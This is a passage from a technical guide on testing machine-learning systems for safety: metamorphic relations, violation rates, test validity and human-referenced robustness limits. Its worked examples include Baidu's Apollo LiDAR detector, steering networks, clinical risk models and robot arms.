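Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found some real data sets on which models with higher test accuracy did worse on new data. In such cases, a team that picks its model by test accuracy will miss the one that does best on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies one way this can happen, which is when the training data contain both wrong labels and "nuisance" features that have no bearing on the right answer.

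A more common problem in safety work is that good candidate models often have test scores that are too similar. The blood-cell models in the hematology study all scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on familiar images. That range is too narrow to fit a meaningful line, and the test score hardly helps in choosing between the models.

Other methods try to predict performance on new data from unlabelled images, for example by using the model's confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they fail when subgroups differ in a feature that was strongly but misleadingly linked to the label in training. Chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs are one such feature. Without such links, the predictions were much better, though still far from exact. On one image collection, the model rankings from five of the methods had an average correlation of 0.64 to 0.79 with actual performance,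 depending on the category.

### Predicting an average and bounding a rare failure

Even a perfect line would give weaker support to a claim about rare failures. Suppose that a is 1 and b is −0.5. The line then predicts:

| Error rate on the test set | Error rate on new data | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 times |
| 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 times |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.5 times |

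The better the model, the larger the factor by which its error rate grows, even though its accuracy falls by less. The last two rows are extrapolations, since Miller and colleagues fitted their lines to benchmark models with error rates far above 10⁻⁴. Nobody knows whether the lines stay straight at error rates that low.

R² also measures how well accuracy separates good models from bad ones, but a safety claim is about one model and one kind of error. Two detectors can be at the same point on the line even if only one of them misses every person lying in the road.

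Finally, a developer needs labelled images from a new hospital to fit the line there, and once they have those images, it is better to test the chosen model on them directly. The line can save effort when comparing candidate models, but to claim an error rate below 10⁻⁴ at that hospital, the developer still needs about 30,000 independent cases without an error, all from that hospital's patients and equipment.

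## Testing with changes that should not alter the answer

Someone has to check the label on each of the 30,000 cases needed at a new hospital. Unlabelled inputs are much easier to get, because scanners and car sensors produce them all day. Metamorphic testing can use them because it doesn't require anyone to know the correct answers. It compares a model's answers to an input and to an altered copy of it, and looks for pairs of answers that cannot both be right.

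### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output is correct, such as the labels of a test set. Testers face the oracle problem when they have no oracle for new inputs, or when using it takes too many resources. A LiDAR sensor, which measures distances with laser pulses, can return more than a million points a second, and no person can check whether driving software has interpreted them all correctly. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still describes the oracle problem as a major bottleneck in validating such software. Fuzzing, which feeds a program random inputs, does not solve the problem because it mostly finds program crashes, and a detector that overlooks a pedestrian keeps running.

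Ordinary programs have the same problem. Liu, Luu and colleagues, in *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. With ten fully connected points there are 109,601 possible routes from A to B, so checking the answer by listing them all is tedious. But a detour through a third point C can never be shorter than the shortest route:

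distance(A, C) + distance(C, B) ≥ distance(A, B)

If the program returns 4 km from A to C, 5 km from C to B and 11 km from A to B, at least one answer is wrong, because the shortest route from A to B cannot be longer than the route through C. The tester can tell this without knowing any of the true distances. This kind of rule is called a metamorphic relation.

### From a requirement to a violation rate

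For a detector that has to find obstacles on the road, the procedure might go as follows:

1. **Choose a relation from a requirement.** If the detector has to work in light rain, adding light rain to an image should not make it lose an obstacle.
2. **Collect source inputs.** These can be unlabelled images from the operating domain.
3. **Run the model** on the source inputs and store its outputs.
4. **Generate a changed copy** of each source input, here with software that draws rain.
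5. **Run the same model** on the changed copies.
6. **Compare the two outputs** in each pair and count the pairs that break the relation.

Written formally, f is the model, x a source input, g the change, and R the rule that the two outputs have to satisfy. Over n pairs:

violation rate = (1/n) Σ 1[R(f(xᵢ), f(g(xᵢ))) is false]

The term in the sum equals 1 for a pair that breaks the rule and 0 for any other pair.

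Many relations require the output to stay the same, but others require it to change in a certain direction or by a certain amount. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (Wu, E and Chen, 2026) defines the first three types below for medical predictions. The last comes from *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026).

| Type of relation | Condition | Example |
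| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged output | f(g(x)) differs from f(x) by less than ε | A different entry for ethnicity leaves the predicted risk of sepsis as it was |
| Output must not fall | f(g(x)) ≥ f(x) − ε | The predicted risk of death does not fall when organ failure worsens |
| Output must not rise | f(g(x)) ≤ f(x) + ε | The predicted risk of deterioration does not rise when blood oxygen improves |
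| Nothing lost | O ⊆ O′ | Every obstacle in O, the set detected before the change, is also in O′, the set detected after it |
| Proportionate change | α·s ≤ d ≤ β·s | When an object moves a distance s, the path of the robot reaching for it shifts by a distance d within set bounds |

The tolerance ε allows for differences too small to matter. Wu and colleagues set it to 0.01 for relations that limit which way the output can move, and to 0.05 for relations that require the output to stay the same. For example, if a model predicts a patient's risk of death as 0.30 and the tester then raises the organ-failure score, the prediction may fall by at most 0.01. A drop to 0.295 would pass, but a drop to 0.27 would violate the relation.

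For a classifier whose answer should stay the same, the violation rate also puts a limit on the error rate. If the model gives different answers to two versions of an image that have the same correct label, at least one answer is wrong. Every violation therefore includes an error on the source image, the changed image or both, so that:

error rate on changed inputs ≥ violation rate − error rate on source inputs

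Suppose a model gets 1% of its test images wrong, and changes its answer on 12% of the test images when the light is dimmed. If the labels are still correct after dimming, the model must get at least 11% of the dimmed images wrong. An ordinary test would measure only the 1% error rate, because it includes only one version of each scene.

### Extra points and shifted points in LiDAR data

Liu and colleagues credit an experiment that Zhou and Sun published in 2019, among other studies, with showing that the method is promising for driving software. Zhou and Sun tested Apollo, the software that the Chinese technology company Baidu uses in its self-driving vehicles. Apollo looks up the drivable area on a detailed map, discards all LiDAR points outside it, and uses a neural network to search the remaining points for obstacles.

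The relation comes from Baidu's own description of this filter. Adding a few points outside the drivable area should not make Apollo miss any obstacle it detected inside that area before, so O ⊆ O′. For example, an insect 100 metres away should not stop Apollo from detecting a pedestrian in front of the car.

Zhou and Sun used data that Baidu's engineers had recorded one morning in September 2017. For each of three settings, they drew 1,000 frames at random and scattered extra points outside the drivable area. They then ran Apollo on both versions of each frame, for 6,000 runs in all.

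| Points added | Pairs in which Apollo detected fewer obstacles | Violation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 27 of 1,000 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 121 of 1,000 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 335 of 1,000 | 33.5% |

A frame normally contains more than 100,000 points, so even the largest setting added less than 1%. Apollo stopped detecting some obstacles in all four of its categories, most often cars, followed by pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects. In one frame, adding ten points caused it to miss a pedestrian.

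To keep the check simple, Zhou and Sun compared only the number of obstacles in the two sets. If O′ has fewer obstacles than O, it always breaks the relation, because it cannot contain everything in O. But if Apollo stops detecting a pedestrian and reports a non-existent car elsewhere, the relation is broken while the number stays the same, so the pair passes. The true violation rates are therefore at least as high as those in the table.

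It is less clear how often a car would lose an obstacle on the road, because the experiment left out Apollo's tracker, which follows obstacles from frame to frame and might bridge a one-frame gap. Zhou and Sun report no control in which Apollo processed the same unchanged frame twice, so random variation between runs could account for some of the 2.7%, though not for the rise to 33.5%.

They reported the fault to Baidu in March 2018, eight days before an Uber test car running different software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Baidu's engineers confirmed the fault and suggested data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the data to the training set.

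The stray points in this experiment were artificial, but every LiDAR sensor has some measurement error. In *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) tested whether that error alone can disturb a detector. Their tool, SORBET, moves points by no more than 2 cm, the stated accuracy of the recordings they used. It can also remove 60% of the points on each obstacle to imitate a dark surface that reflects less laser light. They ran five detectors on 3,769 frames from KITTI, a public driving dataset.

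| Detector | Change in obstacles detected, points moved up to 2 cm | Obstacles whose position changed by over 10 cm, same shifts | Change in obstacles detected, 60% of obstacle points removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointPillar | 9.6% | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Point RCNN | 17.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Voxel RCNN | 6.4% | 7.4% | 15.0% |
| TED | 3.1% | 1.7% | 9.8% |
| Apollo | 6.8% | 16.0% | 20.1% |

(The first two columns give the largest result from three patterns of random shifts across the whole frame.)

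When Pham and colleagues repeated runs on identical input, Point RCNN's results varied by four to seven obstacles, compared with a change of 2,285 after the shifts, so randomness explains almost none of the effect.

The scoring rule probably explains more. It counts a car as detected only if the predicted and labelled boxes overlap by at least 70% of the space they cover together. Before any change, the average overlap was only 70% to 80%, so many boxes were close to the limit. A slight shift could turn a detection into a miss even though the detector still placed a box on the car. The 17.5% is therefore not a reliable measure of the share of obstacles that vanished.

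Pham and colleagues also fed typical position errors to software that predicts where other road users will go. The predictions of Trajectron++, a research model, mostly moved by less than 0.3 metres, which is within the roughly one metre that a car in the middle of its lane has to spare on each side. Apollo's predictions moved much further, in some settings by more than 10 metres on average along the direction of travel. That result comes from a single simulated scene with one other vehicle.

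The researchers first tried the remedy that Baidu's engineers had suggested by retraining four of the detectors on data in which two thirds of the frames had shifted points. This had little effect. The number of changed detections fell by 10.6% for the detector that improved most, and by 0.8% for Point RCNN, which had been the most sensitive.

### Steering angles and backgrounds in camera images

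*DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2017) applied metamorphic testing to neural networks that steer a car from camera images. An image rarely has one correct steering angle, but the angle should stay about the same if only the light or the weather changes. The tool altered road images to imitate different weather, lighting and lens distortion, and flagged cases where the steering angles for the original and altered images clearly differed. It chose its test images partly by neuron coverage, a measure of how many of the network's neurons a test activates.

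The tool found thousands of steering errors in three networks that had done well in a public competition run by the online school Udacity. The networks did not control commercial vehicles, so the errors are evidence about the method more than about cars on the road.

Liu and colleagues later tested three networks from the same competition on 5,615 images with 75 new relations, which involved rain, snow, gravel, brightness and the position of other vehicles. For one network, the average violation rate was 37.8% at the strictest threshold for how much the steering could differ and 0.4% at the loosest, so a violation rate means little without the threshold.

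Classifiers can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. If most photographs of keyboards also show a computer mouse, a network may learn to answer "keyboard" when it sees a mouse. In *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) looked for such cases with two relations. The answer should stay similar when the background changes, and it should differ when the object is removed. They changed the background in 25 ways, such as moving the object into another picture, and removed the object in 13 ways, such as painting over it.

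For each changed image they compared p, the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and j, the rank of that label among the model's answers. With p′ and j′ for the values after the change, the two scores are:

background changed: [1 − max(0, p − p′)/p] · [1 − max(0, 1/j − 1/j′)]

object removed: [max(0, p − p′)/p] · max(0, 1/j − 1/j′)

Suppose a classifier ranks "keyboard" first with a probability of 0.8. On a new background, the label stays first but its probability falls to 0.6, which gives a score of 0.75. When the keyboard is painted over, the label drops to second and its probability falls to 0.4, which gives a score of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The object-relevancy score is the average, 0.5. It would be close to 1 for a model that used only the keyboard and close to 0 for one that used only the background.

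Across ten image classifiers, over 5.3% of correct answers relied on irrelevant features, where an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's top five. For ten object detectors the figure was over 8.5%, and for some individual models it was as high as 29.1%. Accuracy counts all of these answers as correct. The test and training photographs come from the same source, so computer mice appear next to keyboards in both. Chest drains offered a similar shortcut in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Metamorphic testing can expose such shortcuts because it separates the object from its usual surroundings.

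In the journal version, *To what extent do DNN-based image classification models make unreliable inferences?* (2021), the same team examined 21 classifiers and found thousands of such answers in each. Small objects were more often affected. For models that assign one label per image, the team estimated that 96.4% of the answers flagged by changing the background were actually unreliable, compared with only 64.1% of those flagged by altering the object.

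### Predictions that should move in one direction

Doctors often know which way a risk should move, even when nobody knows a patient's exact risk. Wu and colleagues wrote 12 relations for intensive care, most of them based on clinical guidelines. One is that the predicted risk of death should not fall when a patient's lactate, a blood value that rises in septic shock, exceeds 4 mmol/L. In July 2026 they reported a pilot study of the approach on a simpler problem, predicting heart disease from 13 features in a public data set of 303 patients.

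The researchers trained three models, tested them on 61 patients, and applied five relations. Under the first four, the predicted risk must not fall. Under the last, which changes the patient's sex, the predicted risk must stay the same. This requirement is medically doubtful because sex affects the risk of heart disease.

| Change to the patient's record | Logistic regression (AUROC 0.871) | Random forest (AUROC 0.900) | Neural network (AUROC 0.849) |
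| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age 5 years higher | 0.0% | 32.8% | 39.3% |
| Resting blood pressure 15 mmHg higher | 67.2% | 31.1% | 49.2% |
| Cholesterol 30 mg/dl higher | 80.3% | 45.9% | 29.5% |
| ST depression 1.0 higher | 86.9% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Sex swapped | 86.9% | 63.9% | 27.9% |

The violation rates range from 27.9% to 86.9%, apart from the one that is zero. ST depression is a sign on a heart tracing that the heart may not be getting enough blood, so a model that predicts lower risk when ST depression increases has the relationship backwards. AUROC does not reveal this error because the model can still rank patients well using the other features.

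Logistic regression gives each feature a single weight, which makes the cause easy to see. The weight for age was positive, so predicted risk could not fall as age rose, and the violation rate was zero. The weights for cholesterol and ST depression were negative, so raising either one lowered the predicted risk for every patient. Patients passed these two tests only if the drop was 0.01 or less.

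The data file may contain an error. In the original records, 164 of the 303 patients, or 54%, did not have heart disease. Wu and colleagues report that 54.5% of the patients in their file did have it, so somebody may have swapped the two labels. A swap would explain the negative weights for known risk factors, and AUROC would not detect it, because a model trained and tested on swapped labels ranks patients just as well. If the labels were swapped, testing with these relations revealed a serious mistake in the data rather than in the models.

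Wu and colleagues also planted a fault by reversing the sign of every blood pressure reading, so that 130 became −130, and retraining the models. AUROC changed by at most 0.007, but the violation rate for blood pressure fell to zero from between 31% and 67%. They present this drop as evidence that the method is sensitive to the fault.

The result was zero because no patients were tested, as they explain in a note to their results. Their software skips any record with an impossible value, and with negative blood pressures it skipped all 61 patients. The range check exposed the fault, and a developer could run that check without any metamorphic relation. The experiment shows that AUROC can miss a gross error in data processing, but it is weak evidence that metamorphic relations catch such errors.

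Clinicians have also not reviewed the heart disease relations, and no one has checked that real patient data follow the claimed direction. Wu and colleagues propose both as validation steps.

### Faults in the training code

All the tests so far examine a trained model. Rehman and Izurieta (2025), in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, test the program that trains it. A programming mistake in that program can leave accuracy almost unchanged. They cite two earlier studies in which researchers deliberately put faults into such programs and still obtained nearly the same high accuracy.

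Rehman and Izurieta tested two programs that train networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Because the random seed makes networks differ slightly even when the program is correct, they trained 30 networks on the original images and 30 on changed ones, then compared the two groups statistically. Their seven relations involve blurring, sharpening, flipping, mirroring or rotating the images, adding a small rectangle near the edge, and scattering dots that imitate dust on the machine. Each change applies to both the training and test images, so the networks should learn equally well from the original and changed versions.

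In one illustration, six networks trained on original images assign an average probability of 0.74 to a certain answer, while six trained on changed images assign it 0.53. If the decision threshold is 0.5, both groups give the same answer and accuracy does not change, but the gap between the probabilities still suggests a fault.

Rehman and Izurieta placed seven faults in each program, and the relations detected six in both. The undetected fault made every network return the same class and probabilities for all test images, regardless of the training run. The outputs for original and changed images therefore always matched, so all seven relations held despite the fault.

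A false-alarm rate should also accompany the detection rate. The procedure treats a difference as significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If a tester applied that rule separately to all 624 test images of a correct program, about 31 would show a significant difference by chance. An assessor should ask how many violations the same procedure reports before anyone plants a fault.

### Robots and systems of several models

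The oracle problem takes another form in robots, because a robot can complete its task and still move dangerously. Valle and colleagues tested five models that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick the apple", into motor commands for a simulated robot arm. The usual check covers only the outcome, such as whether the arm has lifted the object at least 2 cm.

Valle and colleagues began with 1,864 runs that had passed this check and made five altered versions of each. Three versions should leave the arm's path about the same. One replaces the verb with a synonym, one adds an irrelevant object away from the target, and one changes the light. The other two should change the path, because one instructs the arm not to do the task and the other moves the target. The researchers measured the distance between the two paths in each of the 9,320 pairs of original and altered runs,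 and applied three thresholds.

| Threshold | Failures found only by the usual check | Found only by a relation | Found by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 m | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 |
| 0.2 m | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 |
| 0.3 m | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 |

The relations flagged 77%, 48% and 25% of the pairs at the three thresholds. These rates are weak evidence about the robots because they depend largely on how Valle and colleagues set the thresholds. They had chosen values that about 20%, 50% and 80% of the distances in a preliminary test fell below.

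In a sample of 192 reviewed by two experts, the usual check mostly caught unfinished tasks, while the relations also caught collisions, unsteady movements and needless detours, some of them in runs where the robot completed its task. Adding an irrelevant object was the most disruptive change, with the highest violation rate in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task at the loosest threshold.

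Testers can also search for changes that cause failures. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) describes a tool that combines several changes to an image and uses a search algorithm to find combinations that alter what a litter-collecting robot recognises. This finds faults efficiently, but the share of violations in such a search does not estimate how often the robot will fail in use, because the algorithm favours difficult images that the robot would meet less often at sea.

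When several models work together, a developer cannot tell from a wrong final output alone which model to repair. SETA, a tool by Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), checks relations for each model separately. They applied it to a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, in which a detector finds objects such as signals and speed signs and passes some of them to specialised classifiers. SETA adds artificial fog, snow or blur to the images. Among the pairs of original and altered images in which any model broke a relation, it counts how often each model did so. If the detector broke its relations in 80 of 100 such pairs and the speed-sign classifier in 40, SETA would assign the detector 80/120, or two thirds, of the blame.

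In fog, the published scores are 0.45 for the detector, 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the signal classifier. Under the formula they should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.85, so they are safer to use for ranking the models than as shares of the blame.

A more serious problem for safety is the direction of one relation. In the Apollo experiment, every obstacle detected before the change had to be detected afterwards (O ⊆ O′). Chowdhury and D'Souza require the reverse, that every object detected afterwards was also detected before (O′ ⊆ O). Their relation catches objects that the detector falsely detects in the fog, but a detector that loses every object satisfies it. SETA records when a classifier stops running because the detector has lost its object, but it cannot record the loss of an obstacle this way if the obstacle has no classifier of its own. If the hazard is a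 collision with something on the track, the relation has to be O ⊆ O′. Chowdhury and D'Souza's relation suits a different hazard, such as emergency braking for an obstacle that does not exist.

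## Deciding what a violation or a pass means

When a pair of inputs breaks a metamorphic relation, either the model has made an error or the test is faulty. When a pair satisfies the relation, both answers may still be wrong. For a classifier whose answer should stay the same, there are five possibilities:

| Answer to the source input | Answer to the changed input | Test result |
| --- | --- | --- |
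| Right | Right | Pass |
| Right | Wrong | Violation |
| Wrong | Right | Violation |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Pass |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Violation |

The table assumes that changing the input did not change the correct answer. But artificial fog can be thick enough to hide a pedestrian, and distorting a 5 can turn it into a 6. If the model then changes its answer, the tester records a violation even though the new answer may be correct.

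### How often the test is at fault

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines a test input as valid if a person can confidently give it one of the labels that the task allows. The input need not look realistic, so a crudely edited photograph of a dog can still be valid for an animal classifier.

Riccio and Tonella examined five test generators, which are programs that alter or create images until a classifier gives an unexpected answer. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the internal values from which a generative network draws an image. DeepJanus turns a digit into a line drawing and bends the lines. The starting images all showed the digit 5 or, for ImageNet, a pizza. 220 people judged the results, two for each image, and Riccio and Tonella left out images when the two disagreed about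 validity.

In each cell below, the first figure is the share of images that people found valid, and the second is the share of those valid images that kept their original label.

| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
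| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | – |

The generators had reported every one of these images as a classifier error. Of Sinvad's house-number images, 90% were valid, meaning they looked like real house numbers, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5. About 8% of its reported errors were therefore real. In many of the others, the classifier may have read the new digit correctly.

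This problem gets worse as models improve. In earlier work, Riccio and Tonella found that images generated to fool a good classifier were more likely to be invalid than those generated to fool a poor one. Suppose a change makes the expected answer wrong for 1% of images, and each of these images produces a violation. If the model makes real errors on another 9%, one violation in ten comes from a faulty test. If it makes real errors on only 0.1%, ten violations in eleven come from faulty tests.

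Spoiled images also weaken the lower limit on the error rate that a violation rate provides:

error rate on changed inputs ≥ violation rate − error rate on source inputs − share of spoiled inputs

In the earlier example, where a model changed its answer on 12% of dimmed images, the limit was 11%. If dimming made 3% of the images too dark for anyone to label, the limit falls to 8%. A developer can estimate the share of spoiled images by asking people to label a random sample of the changed images without seeing the model's answers. If none of 299 sampled images are spoiled, the share is below 1% at 95% confidence.

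### Automated validity checks

Because human review is slow, researchers have tried to automate it. Riccio and Tonella tested two validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Each uses a network that learns to compress and rebuild the classifier's training images, and rejects any test image that the network rebuilds badly. On average, the validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people on 78%, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match.

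It is a poor match for this purpose, because a validator that accepted every image would have agreed with people more often. People found about 88% of the images valid, averaged in the same way, so that validator would have agreed with them about 88% of the time. The published counts include 95 images that both reviewers rejected. SelfOracle rejected 29 of these and DAIV rejected 40. All of SelfOracle's 29 and 30 of DAIV's 40 were house numbers from DeepJanus. The two validators rejected almost all the DeepJanus house numbers, including all 46 that people could read. Neither validator rejected any ImageNet images.

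People judge whether an image means anything, but the validators check only whether it resembles the training data. A black-and-white drawing of a house number is legible but looks unlike any photograph in the data, while a meaningless jumble of realistic textures can resemble the data closely enough to pass. Neither validator checks the label, so neither could detect that a 5 had become a 1.

In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) still have people label images, but fewer of them. Their validator uses active learning, in which software selects the images whose labels would improve it most. It also compares original and altered images on several measures instead of one. Its average accuracy was at least 12.9% better than that of the methods they compared it with.

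### Tests made by generative AI

Better image generators have not removed the need for review. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, put three kinds of generative model into the same search program. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) learn to compress and rebuild images, generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn to fool a second network that looks for fakes, and diffusion models learn to turn noise into pictures step by step. The study involved 364 human assessors. This table gives the reported errors that they confirmed as valid images with the original label, when the program altered images in large steps:

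| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Only 363 of the 1,104 reported errors, or 33%, were real by this standard. Diffusion models produced the most confirmed errors on photographs and the fewest on digits. (The paper says that on CIFAR-10 they kept up to 32 times as many labels as GANs, but 37 against 5 is about seven times.)

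Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or labels. But in their tests on images of house numbers, larger steps did seem to do harm, at least with the diffusion model. People confirmed 15 of its 66 reported errors with small steps, but only 4 of 95 with large steps.

All these programs search for images that change the classifier's answer, and changing an image's true label is an easy way to do that. Applying a fixed change such as light rain doesn't involve a search, so it probably produces fewer invalid test images, but the tester still has to decide how much rain is fair.

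### Using people to set the limit

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that a change which does not affect a person's decision should not affect the model's either. They turn this into a test in four steps:

1. **Measure the visible change.** The setting of an image filter is a poor measure, because brightening a dark photograph makes objects easier to see and brightening a bright one makes them harder to see. Hu and colleagues instead use 1 − VIF, where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. The result is 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image, and 1 if nothing recognisable is left.
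2. **Choose the changes.** They took 50 image transformations from two software libraries, compared them with a checklist of hazards in computer vision, and selected eight: shifted colour channels, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and random noise.
3. **Test people.** About 2,000 participants saw images for a fifth of a second each and said whether they contained a car.
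4. **Find the limit.** Software sorts the images by visible change and finds the point at which people start to do significantly worse than on the originals. On ImageNet photographs, people's accuracy held up to a visible change of 0.84 for frost, but only 0.48 for colour jitter.

Within these limits the model has to meet two requirements. Correctness preservation means that its accuracy on changed images is no lower than on the originals. Prediction preservation means that it keeps its original answer as often as it does on images that have hardly changed. The second requirement needs no labels, and its limits come from the consistency of people's answers (0.91 for frost). Both use the same confidence test:

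estimated loss + 1.645 × standard error ≤ 0

One of the models was ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. With random noise, its accuracy at recognising cars fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, a loss of 0.45 percentage points with a standard error of 0.61. The upper bound on the loss is 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61, or 1.45 points, so the model fails. It also fails on prediction preservation, with a loss of 0.11 points and an upper bound of 0.85.

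None of the 13 models met the requirements at 95% confidence. Models tested on ImageNet lost only 0.1 to 0.5 points of accuracy, while those tested on the smaller CIFAR-10 images lost 0.8 to 8 points.

The confidence test makes this result almost inevitable. A model that lost no accuracy would pass only 5% of the time, because passing requires measurably better results on the damaged images. By contrast, the limit ignores any human loss too small to be statistically significant. A more sensible test would allow the model a small loss based on the safety target. With an allowance of 1.5 points, ResNet50 would pass both requirements for noise. Whether 1.5 points is acceptable depends on the hazard. It cannot be judged from the published accuracy, which combines missed cars and false alarms.

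The limits also depend on the fifth of a second that people had to look. A driver who looks for longer may recognise a car through heavier frost, so a model could meet the requirement and still miss cars that most drivers would see.

### Newer models against people

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by members of the same group, tested 21 models on 14 kinds of image damage and compared them with 7,718 people. The models included more recent ones such as DINOv2 and CLIP, and the images ranged from untouched to unrecognisable. No model matched average human accuracy over the full range, and the gap was largest for blur. With random noise, three models were at least as consistent as people, and were also more accurate than people once the visible change exceeded 0.85.

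Shen and colleagues also found gaps in ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark for such damage, which applies each change at five fixed strengths. For the nine changes they checked, its images covered only 33% to 59% of the visible range. A model can therefore score well on it without being tested on light noise, for example.

A year later the best models had caught up on some tests. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) invented six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. They tested 58 image models and 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each image. The best models roughly matched the best person on three distortions and clearly beat the best person on the other three.

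Even so, models and people tended to fail on different images. Li and colleagues measured how much the two sets of errors overlapped, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means exactly the same errors, and found values from 0 to 0.4. A model can therefore be as accurate as people on average and still miss a pedestrian whom almost any driver would notice. A tester applying Hu and colleagues' principle strictly would have to look separately at the images that people got right.

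### From violations to harm

A violation rate depends on how often the tester applies each change and at what strength, just as an ordinary error rate depends on the mix of test inputs. So even a violation rate that counts only real errors doesn't measure how often the system would fail on the road. Hu and colleagues spread the filter settings evenly and acknowledge that the right spread depends on where the system operates.

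Many violations are also harmless, such as calling a bus a truck. To get closer to a hazard rate, an assessor could start with the 12% violation rate for dimmed images and narrow it down:

| Step | Assumed share | Images remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations among dimmed images | 12% | 12% |
| Real errors on the dimmed image | 80% of those | 9.6% |
| Errors that lose a pedestrian | 25% of those | 2.4% |
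| Images in use that are this dim | 5% of all | 0.12% |

The final figure is still a rate per image, not a rate of collisions.

In *Metamorphic Fuzz Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Han and Zhou (2020) tested Baidu's Apollo software in a simulator, using deliberately unrealistic scenes in which obstacles suddenly appeared or vanished. A crash in such a scene may not be the software's fault, since no car can avoid an obstacle that appears a metre in front of it. Han and Zhou therefore used metamorphic relations to separate genuine failures from false alarms, and recorded a genuine failure rate of 3.7%. Apollo's developers confirmed some of the failures, which is good evidence of faults in the software. But the 3.7% cannot be converted into failures per mile, because it comes from scenes that do not occur on real roads.

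### What a pass can support

A pass is most useful in combination with labelled tests. If the model is wrong on a changed image, then either it was already wrong on the source image or its answer changed. As long as the change preserves labels, this gives an upper limit:

error rate on changed inputs ≤ error rate on source inputs + violation rate

Suppose a model makes no errors on 2,995 labelled images taken in dry weather, and shows no violations on 2,995 unlabelled images from the same source after software adds rain. Each result rules out a rate above 10⁻³ at 95% confidence. Adding the two bounds gives an error rate in artificial rain of at most 2 × 10⁻³. The confidence in this combined bound is at least 90%, because either bound could be wrong. This extends the labelled result to artificial rain without labelling more images, but the combined bound applies to real rain only if the artificial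 rain resembles it closely enough.

Without the labelled test, a pass provides no such limit. A detector that misses the same 10% of pedestrians before and after every change has a violation rate of zero. A detector that never reports anything also satisfies the rule that no obstacle may be lost, because it never detected one.

A pass also covers only the changes that somebody thought to test. Hu and colleagues' hazard checklist had 954 relevant entries, and their eight transformations each represented one. Their measure of visible change suits noise, blur and colour, but not geometric changes such as rotation, and they left out hazards that develop over time. Such a checklist is still useful to an assessor because it shows which changes were not tested.

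Training can weaken the evidence further. Li and colleagues point out that the huge collections of web images used to train recent models already contain blurred, noisy and snowy pictures. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean only that the model has seen such damage before. They demonstrated how much exposure matters by training one large model on their own distortions:

| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
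| --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Undistorted | 99.8% | 99.2% |

If fog is the hazard, training on foggy images is a sensible remedy, and a good score on new foggy images is still evidence about how the system handles fog. It is much weaker evidence about conditions the developer did not foresee. To get evidence about those conditions, the developer should keep some kinds of image change out of training altogether, and the assessor should ask for a list of the kinds that were included.

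### Several changes at once

A lane detector may handle fog or motion blur alone but fail when they occur together. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Eight changes, each either absent or at one of five strengths, produce about 1.7 million combinations, but only 740 of them involve one or two changes.

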